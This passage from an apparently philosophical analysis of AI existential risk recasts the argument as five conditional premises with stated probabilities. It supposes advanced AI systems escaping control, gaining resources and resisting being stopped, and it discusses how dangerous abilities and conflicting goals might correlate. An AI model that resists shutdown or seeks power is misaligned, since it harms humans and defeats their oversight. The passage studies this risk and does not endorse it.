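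A single score would avoid these shifts only if it predicted every relevant ability well enough. The large general factor in studies of language models makes this look plausible, but much of that factor may reflect the size and age of the models. To be valid, the argument has to name the abilities and make each step conditional on the ones before it:

1. AI systems will probably exceed a stated level on the abilities that AI design requires.
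2. If they do, AI systems will probably follow that exceed a stated level on the abilities needed to escape control and do great harm, and people will give some of them enough access and time to use those abilities.
3. If so, at least one of these systems will probably have a final goal that conflicts with human survival.
4. If so, that system will probably try to gain resources and resist being stopped.
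5. If it tries, it will probably succeed and do great harm.

If "probably" means a chance of at least 80% in each step, the chance of great harm is at least 33%. Lower figures could still leave a risk worth worrying about. The growth and power premises are now claims about named abilities, and the last step includes the bridge premise, which links test scores to real success.

The third step requires more than Bostrom's possibility claim. Suppose half of all advanced systems have the dangerous abilities and half have goals that conflict with human survival. If abilities and goals are independent, a quarter of the systems have both. A positive correlation could raise that share to as much as half, and a negative one could lower it to zero. The possibility claim is compatible with all three figures.
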